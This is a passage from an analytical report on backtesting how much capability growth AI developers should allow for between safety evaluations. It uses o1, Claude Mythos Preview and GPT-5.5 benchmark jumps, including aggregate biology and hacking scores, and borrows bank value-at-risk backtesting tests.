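The figure also depends on the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain in effective compute was four times as large on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement, or a gain of about 1x, on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined. Whether a 6x buffer is large enough therefore depends on which test the developer uses to define performance.

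Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. The estimates leave out other improvements in algorithms, which could make the figure for reasoning too low. A very large multiple may also correspond to a training run that nobody could carry out, because there is not enough text to train on.

The bigger problem with the reply is that this version of effective compute is derived from benchmark scores. That makes it a capability index in units of compute, which can no longer be used to predict those scores. An evaluator could have used a curve fitted to GPT models in June 2024 to measure o1 once it existed, but not to predict that a small amount of extra training would be worth a 9x increase in effective compute.

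### From a general index to dangerous abilities

The ECI gives a lot of weight to maths and reasoning, where o1 improved most. OpenAI's GPQA Diamond results show that the gain was uneven even within one test.

| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 2.2 |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 1.0 |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 0.3 |

The set has only 19 biology questions, so the last row is imprecise. The pattern still fits Epoch AI's view that reasoning training helps most where answers are easy to check. A large jump on a general index could therefore come with a much smaller gain in the knowledge needed for a biological weapon.

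In mid-2024, no hazard test had a long enough record to establish its own trend, so the ECI allowance has to be converted to log-odds. GPT-4 scored about 13 ECI points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its log-odds were higher by 1.0 on MMLU and 2.1 on GSM8K, so one ECI point corresponded to roughly 0.08 to 0.16 in log-odds. At that rate, the trend-only allowance of 1.5 points becomes 0.1 to 0.2, and the allowance of 4.3 points, which includes scatter, becomes 0.3 to 0.7.

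The biology scores below come from OpenAI's reports on o1-preview and o1, and the hacking score comes from a joint test by the US and UK governments.

| Proxy | GPT-4o | Later model | Gain in log-odds | Trend-only allowance (0.1–0.2) | With scatter (0.3–0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 57% | 81% (o1-preview) | 1.15 | Miss | Miss |
| Answers judged more accurate than an expert's | 52% | 75% (o1) | 1.04 | Miss | Miss |
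| Virology troubleshooting | 41% | 59% (o1) | 0.73 | Miss | Narrow miss at best |
| BioLP-Bench | about 20% | 33–34% (o1) | about 0.7 | Miss | Borderline at best |
| Cybench, ten attempts | 27.5% | 45% (o1) | 0.77 | Miss | Narrow miss at best |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 67% | 69% (o1-preview) | 0.11 | Covered | Covered |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39% | 39% (o1-preview) | 0 | Covered | Covered |

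### Biology

The September 2024 edition of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* covers o1-preview. ProtocolQA has 108 questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, and Cloning Scenarios has 33 about multi-step work with DNA. The tacit-knowledge test is about things that only people who have done the work, or know someone who has, are likely to know. On all three tests, OpenAI scored the answer the model gave most often in 32 attempts.

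The flat result on tacit knowledge is only partly reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives GPT-4o a score of 69 percent with 10 attempts per question, while the later report gives it 67 percent with 32 attempts. This 2-point difference is as large as the gain from GPT-4o to o1-preview.

The December edition, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), adds 50 tacit-knowledge questions without answer options, taken from experts' own careers. All the o1 models beat GPT-4o on these by at least 11 percentage points. Removing the options from ProtocolQA had the opposite effect, leaving o1 only 8 points ahead of GPT-4o and every model below the median expert's 42 percent. Backtests of the same area of skill can therefore pass or fail depending on how the questions are asked.

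The accuracy result is the most relevant to the concern. OpenAI asked biologists to compare a model's answers to long questions about creating a biological threat with answers from a human expert who had internet access. It used research versions of the models without safety training, because the released versions refused many of the questions. The biologists preferred GPT-4o's answers for accuracy about half the time, o1-preview's 72 percent of the time and o1's 75 percent of the time.

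OpenAI rated GPT-4o low for biological threats in 2024, but it rated o1-preview and o1 medium because they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. It judged that they could not enable non-experts to create one. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model rated medium but not one rated high. A growth allowance meant to keep models below high would therefore have been large enough, while one meant to keep them below medium would have been too small within four months.

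Even the tests before release missed some growth. OpenAI ran most of its September tests on a near-final version of o1-preview. That version scored 73 percent on ProtocolQA, and the released version scored 81 percent. The gain is 0.45 in log-odds, which is more than the trend-only allowance for six months. Something similar may have happened with o1. Zvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the released model should be better than the checkpoint used for some of the published scores.

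### Hacking

OpenAI's own hacking tests use more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges. With 10 attempts at each, GPT-4o solved 19 percent of the high-school challenges, none of the college ones and 1 percent of the professional ones. With 12 attempts, o1 solved 46, 13 and 13 percent. OpenAI had also changed its testing method. Between the September and December reports, the score for the released o1-preview rose from 7 to 16 percent on the professional challenges and from 0 to 25 percent on the college ones. A backtest that treated the whole difference between GPT-4o and o1 as capability growth would therefore include gains from better testing. OpenAI rated all these models low risk for hacking.

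The joint government test is a better comparison because it used the same procedure for all the models. The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute each tested o1 before its release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, o1-preview, and the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

US AISI used Cybench's 40 tasks. Each model worked as an agent with standard hacking tools and had ten attempts at each task, with up to 100 messages per attempt.

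| Model | Solved at least once in ten attempts | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.5% | 21.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 32.5% | 26.2% |
| o1-preview | 35.0% | 25.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 35.0% | 29.8% |
| o1 | 45.0% | 34.5% |

The standard errors for the first column of scores are 7 to 8 percentage points, but o1's lead over GPT-4o is less uncertain than they make it look, because most of that error reflects the choice of tasks, which was the same for both models. o1 solved all 11 tasks that GPT-4o solved and 7 others. If either model had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of those 7, o1 would have solved all of them less than 1 percent of the time.

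o1's lead over the other models is much narrower. It solved every task that any of them solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. It managed one of the three in every attempt, another in three of ten and the last only once. Measured from the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of these models at the as-of date, the gain is 0.53 in log-odds. An allowance with scatter might have covered that, depending on the conversion.

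UK AISI's security tests showed no jump in frontier capability. The suite contained 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and experts rated the skill each one required. On tasks for people with technical skills but no security training, o1 solved 79 percent in ten attempts, against 90 percent for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the 13 tasks at the next level, which suit someone with one to three years' security experience, o1 solved 36 percent and Sonnet 46 percent. Both differences are within the margin of error. (The technical report's summary gives o1's score on the 13 tasks as 46 percent, but its results section gives 36, as does NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.)

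For a government tracking the whole industry, even the smallest allowance would have covered o1's performance on this suite. OpenAI's allowance would have had to cover a larger increase, because its own previous models were weaker at hacking than Anthropic's. o1 and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved some of UK AISI's challenges that neither GPT-4o nor o1-preview solved.

US AISI's biology results also depend on which model o1 is compared with. It tested o1 on five sets of questions from LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology research that includes ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios. o1 was roughly level with the best of the other models, which included o1-preview. This is compatible with a large gain over GPT-4o, and it suggests that most of the improvement had already come with o1-preview in September.

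Some of the apparent successes may come from weak elicitation. The version of o1 that the two institutes tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They adapted their software but said that a version more suited to tools might have done better. METR had similar trouble in its autonomy tests, according to OpenAI's December report. With basic agent software, an early checkpoint of o1 did worse than a public model. After METR adapted the software, the checkpoint overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet and performed about as well as people given two hours per task. Even then, METR judged that about 70 percent of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because the model misused its tools.

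## The step to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed that spring. Researchers had fitted trends to hacking tests before these releases, so this backtest can use their earlier estimates. Most of the calculations below use a six-month interval. Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 rules used that interval, and it is now the longest gap the company allows between Risk Reports.

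### The trend in hacking before April 2026

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its internal estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. An allowance for six months of growth covers 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 doublings on the first estimate, which is a 1.7-fold increase in task length, and 6 ÷ 4.7 = 1.28 doublings on the second, which is a 2.4-fold increase.

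In each task in the suite, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target. The tasks require skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes.

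The limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt keeps results comparable over time, but it probably makes recent jumps look smaller than they were. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attacks, and it found that newer models benefit most from a larger budget.

AISI checked the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which puts six months of growth between 2.3x and 2.8x. The estimate from three months earlier lies far outside that range. Leaving out single models is evidently a poor way to judge how much new results can change the estimated trend.

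Two other trends give similar allowances. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's time-horizon method to hacking with help from ten professional security experts. It tested models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's 80 percent success horizons on software tasks, leaving out Mythos Preview.

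| Trend | Doubling time | Six months' growth |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7x |
| Lyptus Research, hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 2.1x |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4x |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 2.7x |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends, so they were above trend whichever as-of date is used. The date does affect the allowance. A company that knew only the November estimate would have reserved 1.7x, while AISI could have used 2.4x from February.

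### Why the shortfall has no upper limit

GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview's perfect record on the suite's six longest tasks, which take an expert 8 to 12 hours. It solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit.

Estimating a model's 80 percent horizon from a fitted curve requires tasks long enough that the model fails fairly often. Without such failures, the results are compatible with a horizon of 15 hours or of several days. AISI's error bars for the two models therefore extend very far upwards, and a backtest can establish only a minimum size for the shortfall.

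Sonnet 4.5's horizon allows a rough calculation of that minimum. Mythos Preview came out just over six months after Sonnet 4.5, so the February trend predicts a horizon of about 39 minutes and the November trend about 27. If Mythos Preview's horizon was at least eight hours, as its perfect record on the longest tasks suggests, the horizon grew at least 30-fold from Sonnet 4.5, or 4.9 doublings. That exceeds the larger allowance by 3.6 doublings, or a factor of about 12.

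This calculation skips the models that Anthropic released in between, including Opus 4.6. A developer that tested each one would have seen smaller jumps. Sonnet 4.5 may also have been below the frontier's trend line, which would exaggerate the shortfall.

Six tasks are also weak evidence about a success rate. A model that can solve 80 percent of all tasks of this length, and always succeeds or always fails on any given one, would still solve all six about a quarter of the time. So the horizon could be equal to the length of these tasks, or even somewhat shorter. AISI also has few human timings for these six tasks, which adds to the uncertainty.

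### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI avoided part of this problem by combining many tests. On its Cyber ECI, published in June 2026, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The Mythos Preview figure is for the April version, not the early checkpoint.

Epoch AI collected published scores from developers, AISI and benchmark leaderboards, reading some off charts. It treated each of the four difficulty levels of AISI's capture-the-flag challenges as a separate benchmark, and for the simulated network attacks it used the average share of steps completed. Where OpenAI had changed its testing setup, Epoch AI split the results into two benchmarks so that the change would not look like progress. It then fitted the index in much the same way as the general ECI.

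Some tests also needed a lower ceiling. ExploitGym tests whether a model can use each of 898 real software vulnerabilities to run its own code on the target. Its creators estimated that this is possible for only 60 to 70 percent of them, so Epoch AI treated 65 percent as a perfect score. Otherwise, models would have been marked down for failing impossible tasks. Epoch AI found that any ceiling of 50 percent or more gave similar results.

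Much of Mythos Preview's lead on the index comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated attacks and an Anthropic test on digital contracts that hold cryptocurrency. ExploitGym and ExploitBench came out after Mythos Preview, so nobody could have used this version of the index to set an allowance in February, though it is a good way to measure the jump in hindsight. The index also includes AISI's results, so the two analyses are not independent.

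The jump from one model to the next includes ordinary growth since the earlier model as well as the new model's lead over the trend. Mythos Preview came two months after Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend, those two months plus Mythos Preview's seven-month lead make the jump worth nine months of normal growth, three more than a six-month allowance covers. Across Epoch AI's interval, the jump ranges from five months, which the allowance covers, to 15, which it does not.

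For GPT-5.5, the same six-month allowance would have been large enough if OpenAI's previous model was on the trend and no more than three months older. But if OpenAI had allowed only for growth over the actual gap between its models, with no scatter term, even a one-month lead would have exceeded the allowance.

Epoch AI's estimate of the shortfall for Mythos Preview is much smaller than the rough one from AISI's data. The AISI-based estimate of 3.6 doublings equals 17 months of growth on the February trend, which is above the top of Epoch AI's interval. The starting point and the small number of long tasks could explain part of the difference. The measures also differ, since AISI's extrapolates task length and Epoch AI's averages over many kinds of test. Both estimates suggest a shortfall, but its size remains very uncertain.

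The evidence is much thinner for finding vulnerabilities than for exploiting them. According to Epoch AI, serious vulnerabilities recorded among 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so some of the increase may reflect spending. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Without a test that holds the budget fixed, nobody can tell whether an allowance for this skill would have been large enough.

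### The jump on Anthropic's own index

Anthropic's AECI can show whether the company's models also jumped in general ability. Anthropic built it by combining Epoch AI's public dataset with its own results, covering about 300 models and several hundred benchmarks in total. Most of the benchmarks are internal, most of the models are external, and few tests link the two groups, so AECI scores cannot be compared directly with public ECI scores.

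Anthropic gave the trend in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the testing report it published with the model. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the figures. A straight line through eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above this line, while Opus 4.7, which came out shortly after it, is only 1.0 above.

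A six-month allowance on that line is 6.8 points. The line rises by 2.3 points in the two months from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it. If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line, the jump was 8.1 points. The six-month allowance falls short of that by 1.3 points, even though it covers three times the actual gap. A two-month allowance would have fallen short by 5.8 points.

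A scatter term could have covered the smaller shortfall. With z = 1.64, this would have required a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and Opus 4.7's distance from the line suggests that ordinary deviations may be about that large. Covering the jump with a two-month allowance would have required a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which seems unlikely for a trend that Anthropic describes as steady enough for a meaningful departure to be noticeable.

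The scores are less certain than this arithmetic implies. In June Anthropic put the best version of Mythos Preview at 158.9, with a 95 percent interval from 156.2 to 162.8. At the lower end, the jump would be about 5.4 points, which the six-month allowance would cover. Anthropic calculates these intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure a model at this level precisely.

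*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the 8.1-point ECI jump into about 2.86 doublings of METR's 50 percent time horizon, from 12 hours to 87. This result depends heavily on the conversion rate. At Epoch AI's rate of roughly 5 ECI points per doubling, the jump would be only 1.6 doublings, for a horizon of about 37 hours. METR's trend since 2023 predicts 1.40 doublings in six months, so a six-month allowance would be only slightly too small at Epoch AI's rate, but less than half the size needed at the paper's rate.

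### The slope ratio and the walk-forward analysis

Anthropic introduced a check for accelerating progress in the Mythos Preview system card. It takes the highest-scoring configuration of each model, keeps only the models that set a new record, and fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen model. The slope ratio is the slope of the later line divided by that of the earlier one. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the meeting point and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

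A single jump can produce a range that wide, because it raises the measured growth rate more when the later segment is short. Suppose every model before Mythos Preview was exactly on the trend line of 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. If the later segment covers two months, the frontier rises 8.1 points instead of the predicted 2.3, a ratio of 3.6. If it covers six months, the frontier rises 12.6 points instead of 6.8, a ratio of 1.9.

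The slope ratio also can't distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting acceleration, because the new model is the last point in the fit. Anthropic said in April that it did not know whether the faster pace would continue. After a one-off jump, the old growth rate still gives the right g for the next interval, applied from a higher starting level, but a lasting acceleration requires a larger g.

Anthropic also ran a walk-forward analysis, refitting the entire index as of each past model's release date. This tested whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out, or whether Mythos Preview was unusual.

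This is almost the backtest that a growth allowance needs. If earlier releases had often looked like breaks too, a developer would have had good reason to add a large scatter term before April. If they had not, Mythos Preview would be a rare miss by an allowance that usually worked. But Anthropic's system card describes the analysis without giving its result, so outsiders can't calculate how often, or by how much, past jumps exceeded the trend.

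The line of 13.6 points a year is not a full substitute because, although Anthropic left Mythos Preview out of the fit, it calculated the older models' scores with the April version of the index or a later one. Benchmark selection is another weakness, and Anthropic calls it the greatest source of uncertainty. The company used the benchmarks its staff regularly track, and a different reasonable set could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

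### Later Claude models

In May, Anthropic used only 11 evaluations to score Claude Opus 4.8, which came out 1.4 points above Opus 4.7 and 2.8 points below Mythos Preview. Both Opus models were on the old trend, so Anthropic was releasing models that matched the old forecast while it already had Mythos Preview, which was well above it.

| Model | Month in 2026 | AECI | 95 percent interval | Compared with the old trend |
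|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | May | 155.5 | | On it |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | Above it, about as far as Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | Above it |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | Above it, about as far as other recent Mythos models |

The scores in the table come from different versions of the index, because Anthropic refits it whenever it adds models. By September, Anthropic had revised Mythos 5 down to 159.5 and Opus 5 to 160.7. Within the September version, the frontier rose by 1.3 points from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1. Subtracting July's score for Opus 5 from September's score for Mythos 5.1 would instead give a fall of 0.1 points.

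Comparisons within a single version show almost normal growth after April. Two months after Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher, close to the 2.3 predicted by the old slope. According to Anthropic, METR, which tested Mythos 5 before release, also called it roughly on trend. Mythos 5.1 gained another 2.5 points in about three months, less than the 3.4 predicted by the old slope. A six-month allowance at the old growth rate would have covered each of these steps by a wide margin.

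In July, when Opus 5 became the first Opus model above the trend, Anthropic still called the evidence inconclusive. By September, it had concluded that Mythos Preview's jump was a one-time event that raised the trend line without making later progress faster.

About two months later, when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic reported that a change of slope now fits AECI scores better than the one-time jump it had described before. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes this passage and gives Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up as 1.88x, with a 95 percent interval from 1.62x to 2.28x. Zvi also judges from the AECI results that Mythos 5.2 is well above Opus 5.5. By his rule of thumb, it gained a little under five points over Mythos 5.1.

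At the old growth rate, a two-month allowance set in September would have been 2.3 points. The November gain was about twice that, but a six-month allowance of 6.8 points would have covered it.

The estimate of 1.88x probably comes largely from the jump in April. The gains since then add up to just under 10 points in about seven months, or at most 16 points a year, which is only about 1.2 times the old slope. Starting from Opus 4.6 instead includes the jump to Mythos Preview and gives about 18 points in nine months, or 23 points a year, which is 1.7 times the old slope. These sums are rough because they combine several versions of the index with Zvi's approximate figure. Even so, they show that one large model can dominate an estimate of the growth rate for months afterwards, and that a developer still has little evidence about how fast its models are improving between jumps.

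### Exploit building after the jump

The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 was much more striking in hacking than on the general index. On AECI, the two models' distances from the trend line differ by 4.8 points, or about four months of growth. Anthropic tested whether the models could turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, with the browser's other defences removed. Mythos Preview built a full exploit in 70.8 percent of 250 trials and Opus 4.7 in 1.2 percent, a difference of 5.3 in log-odds.

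The difference is 2.5 if partial control of the program counts as a success, since the scores are then 86.8 and 35.2 percent. Both differences are far larger than would be expected from the general index. At the conversion rate from the GPT-4 benchmarks, 0.08 to 0.16 in log-odds per ECI point, even the full six-month allowance of 6.8 points corresponds to only 0.5 to 1.1. Opus 4.7 is an imperfect stand-in for the model people would have expected from the trend, because a developer can emphasise or neglect a single skill in training. But a company that watched only its general index in April would have seen a lead of about five months and missed how much exploit building had changed.

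Anthropic's later models stayed near the new level. ExploitBench scores a model out of 16 on its progress towards a complete exploit of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Anthropic reported averages of 9.9 for Mythos Preview and 5.5 for Opus 4.8 when it encouraged the models to keep trying. In July, it reported 10.8 for Mythos 5 and 10.1 for Opus 5. Mythos 5 scored only 0.9 points higher than Mythos Preview, so an allowance that started from Mythos Preview would have had little growth to cover on this test.

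The result is different for a developer that tracks only its Opus models. The step from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 took two months and raised the number of complete exploits from 2 to 99 across about 400 trials. This separate jump came three months after Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. By November, Mythos 5.2 had essentially saturated ExploitBench, according to Zvi.

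## Counting misses when releases are few

GPT-4, o1 and Claude Mythos Preview became well known partly because they were large steps, so misses on those three can't establish how often an allowance fails. Estimating that rate requires a record of every jump over some period, including the small ones. Banks have kept records of this kind for decades, and their supervisors have worked out how much can be concluded from a given number of misses.

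A bank that trades shares or currencies calculates a daily loss limit called value-at-risk. At the 99 percent level, the bank expects to lose more than this limit on one trading day in a hundred. Each such day is called an exception, the banking equivalent of a miss. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate limit produces two or three exceptions a year.

### How banks test a loss limit

In *A review of backtesting and backtesting procedures*, Campbell separates two properties of a good limit. It should fail as often as intended, and one failure should not make another more likely. Kupiec's test checks the first property, and Christoffersen's test checks the second. Both tests are standard, and MathWorks includes them in its risk-management software.

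Kupiec's test compares the intended miss rate, p, with the rate that actually occurred, which is x misses in n observations. The software manual page *kupiec-methods function* gives a formula that rearranges to

LR = 2 × [x·ln((x/n)/p) + (n − x)·ln((1 − x/n)/(1 − p))]

LR is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. If the limit is accurate and n is large, LR exceeds 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time, so a larger value counts as evidence against the limit. If a bank with a 99 percent limit has 7 exceptions in 250 days, x/n is 0.028, p is 0.01 and LR is 5.5, so the limit fails the test. With 6 exceptions, LR is 3.6 and the limit passes.

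The test can also reject a limit for having too few misses, which is useful because a growth allowance that never fails may be far too large.

Christoffersen's test looks at the order of the misses. Let a be the miss rate on days that follow a covered day, b the miss rate on days that follow a miss, and m the overall rate. If misses are independent, a and b should be about equal. The test statistic is

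LR = 2 × [C₀·ln((1 − a)/(1 − m)) + M₀·ln(a/m) + C₁·ln((1 − b)/(1 − m)) + M₁·ln(b/m)]

where C₀ and M₀ are the numbers of covered days and misses that follow a covered day, and C₁ and M₁ are the numbers that follow a miss. The cut-off is again 3.84. Clustered misses matter because, as *Backtesting Value-at-Risk Models* explains, a good model avoids them by reacting quickly when markets become more volatile. For a growth allowance, a run of misses would suggest that the developer is still using an old growth rate after progress has sped up.

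The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, added backtesting to its capital rules with its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The current version, in the committee's *Internal models approach*, sorts banks into three zones by their number of exceptions over the past 250 trading days. A bank's zone helps determine a multiplier on the capital it must hold against trading losses.

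| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use its model.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why there are three zones instead of a single pass mark. An accurate 99 percent limit produces five or more exceptions in 10.8 percent of years, so failing every bank with five or more would reject many accurate models. But a limit that covers only 98 percent of days, and so fails twice as often as it should, still produces four or fewer exceptions in 43.9 percent of years. No cut-off keeps both kinds of error low, even with 250 observations. The amber zone is for results that either an accurate or an inaccurate model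 could plausibly produce.

The multiplier's first step, from 1.50 to 1.70, comes from assuming that losses follow a normal distribution. Five exceptions in 250 days imply 98 percent coverage, and the 99th percentile of a normal distribution is about 1.13 times the 98th, so the multiplier rises by that factor. The Committee adds that real losses can have fatter tails, meaning more extreme values than the normal distribution predicts, which would call for larger increases.

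One of the Committee's counting rules would suit AI tests well. If a bank can't calculate its loss or its limit for a day, that day counts as an exception. Nobody could measure the full size of Mythos Preview's jump on AISI's hacking suite, so under the same rule it would count as a miss. A developer therefore could not improve its record by letting a test become saturated.

### What a dozen releases can prove

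A developer's record is much shorter than a bank's. If an allowance covers a share c of all jumps, and the jumps are independent, the chance that it covers n in a row is cⁿ. An allowance that covers only 80 percent of jumps therefore has an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of covering ten in a row, so ten successes are weak evidence that an allowance covers 95 percent of jumps.

To show with 95 percent confidence that coverage is at least c, a developer needs n jumps without a miss, where n is large enough that cⁿ is below 0.05.

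That number can be roughly converted into years, because The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, or about seven times a year.

| Coverage to be shown | Jumps needed without a miss | Time needed, counting each new leader | Time needed, counting six-month steps |
|---|---|---|---|
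| 80% | 14 | 2 years | 7 years |
| 90% | 29 | 4 years | 14.5 years |
| 95% | 59 | 8 years | 29.5 years |

A single miss raises the requirement for 95 percent coverage from 59 jumps to 93.

Suppose a developer has 12 jumps on record and its allowance missed 2 of them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the allowance's true coverage runs from 52 to 98 percent, so the allowance could be excellent or could miss almost half of all jumps. If the allowance is meant to cover 95 percent of jumps, Kupiec's test gives a statistic of 2.2, which is a pass. A third miss would raise the statistic to 5.4, which is a fail. With no misses, the statistic is 1.2, which is also a pass, so the test can never show from 12 jumps that such an allowance is too large.

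The Committee also gives a rule for setting the zones at other sample sizes. Amber starts at the smallest number of misses for which an accurate model would have that many or fewer at least 95 percent of the time, and red starts where that figure reaches 99.99 percent. For 12 jumps and a 95 percent allowance, amber starts at two misses and red at five. If the allowance actually covered only 80 percent of jumps, it would be green 27 percent of the time, red 7 percent, and amber, which is inconclusive, 65 percent.

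Clustered misses are even harder to detect. If 3 of the 12 jumps are misses and all 3 come in a row, Christoffersen's test gives a statistic of only 3.0, below the cut-off. Both tests also rely on an approximation that is poor for samples this small, so exact probabilities are a better guide.

### Why releases are not independent

All these calculations treat the jumps as independent, which makes the record look more informative than it is, because models share causes. After o1, other developers also trained reasoning models, and every model that has led the index since September 2024 is a reasoning model. If reasoning training made one jump larger than the old trend predicted, it probably did the same for the next.

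Models also share developers. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026, 10 of the 13 models that have set a record since September 2024 are from OpenAI. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) notes that outsiders generally guess, without confirmation, that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 even continue the training of one base model.

Some record-setting releases are barely new models. OpenAI's o3-pro beat o3 by 0.45 points, and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29. Almost any allowance would cover steps that small, so counting them as successes inflates the success rate.

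If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of r, n outcomes count as n/(1 + (n − 1)·r) independent ones for estimating the miss rate, under a standard formula. If r were 0.2, an invented figure, 12 jumps would count as 3.75. The 59 jumps needed to show 95 percent coverage would count as only 4.7, and no number of jumps would count as more than 5. The correlation probably fades as models get further apart in time, so a long record would count for more than the formula implies. Nobody has enough data to estimate r.

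### A record in six-month steps

Measuring the frontier at fixed dates avoids counting two near-identical releases in the same period as separate steps. Epoch AI's table makes this possible from GPT-4 onwards.

The best score was 126.5 in mid-March 2024, 136.6 in September 2024, 142.7 in March 2025, 150.0 in September 2025 and 158.6 in March 2026. It rose by 10.1, 6.0, 7.3 and 8.6 points over the four complete steps.

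The table ends on September 1, 2026, so the fifth step needs another source. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model a score of 166 on Epoch AI's index. Subtracting March's 158.6 would give a gain of 7.4, but this mixes two versions of the index. Lee puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, while the earlier table has it at 161.1.

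Using GPT-5.6 Sol as a link is safer. Astra scores 4 points above Sol in the later version, and Sol scores 2.5 points above the March leader, GPT-5.4 Pro, in the earlier one. The fifth gain is therefore about 6.5 points, though it could be anywhere from 5.5 to 7.5 because Lee's scores are whole numbers.

The table below compares three ways to set the allowance. The whole-history rule uses the average of all six-month gains since GPT-4's release in March 2023. The twelve-month rule uses the average of the last two gains. The third rule adds the usual scatter term, with z = 1.64, to the whole-history average.

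| Six months from | Gain | Whole history | Last twelve months | Whole history plus scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 10.1 | 0.2, miss | 0.2, miss | 0.5, miss |
| September 2024 | 6.0 | 3.5, miss | 5.2, miss | 12.9, covered |
| March 2025 | 7.3 | 4.1, miss | 8.1, covered | 12.1, covered |
| September 2025 | 8.6 | 4.8, miss | 6.7, miss | 12.1, covered |
| March 2026 | about 6.5 | 5.4, miss | 7.9, covered | 12.4, covered |

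The whole-history rule misses all four complete steps and also the fifth. The twelve-month rule misses three of the first four and covers the fifth. Both results for the fifth step hold anywhere between 5.5 and 7.5 points.

Both rules allow only for trend growth, so each should miss about half the time even if the trend is right. The whole-history rule missed all five releases, which would happen by chance once in 32 tries. This is fairly strong evidence that its allowance was too small. Its average includes the year after GPT-4, when frontier capabilities hardly improved, and that lowers the allowance. The twelve-month rule missed three of the five releases. Three or more misses would happen by chance half the time, so this record is no evidence against the rule.

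The rule with scatter missed once in five steps. A true 95 percent allowance would miss at least once in five steps 23 percent of the time, but an allowance with only 60 percent coverage would miss at most once 34 percent of the time. The rule's later successes also depend on that miss, because the gain of 10.1 points increased the scatter in past gains so much that every later allowance was at least 12 points. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the developer would have reserved more than ten months of growth for each later six-month step.

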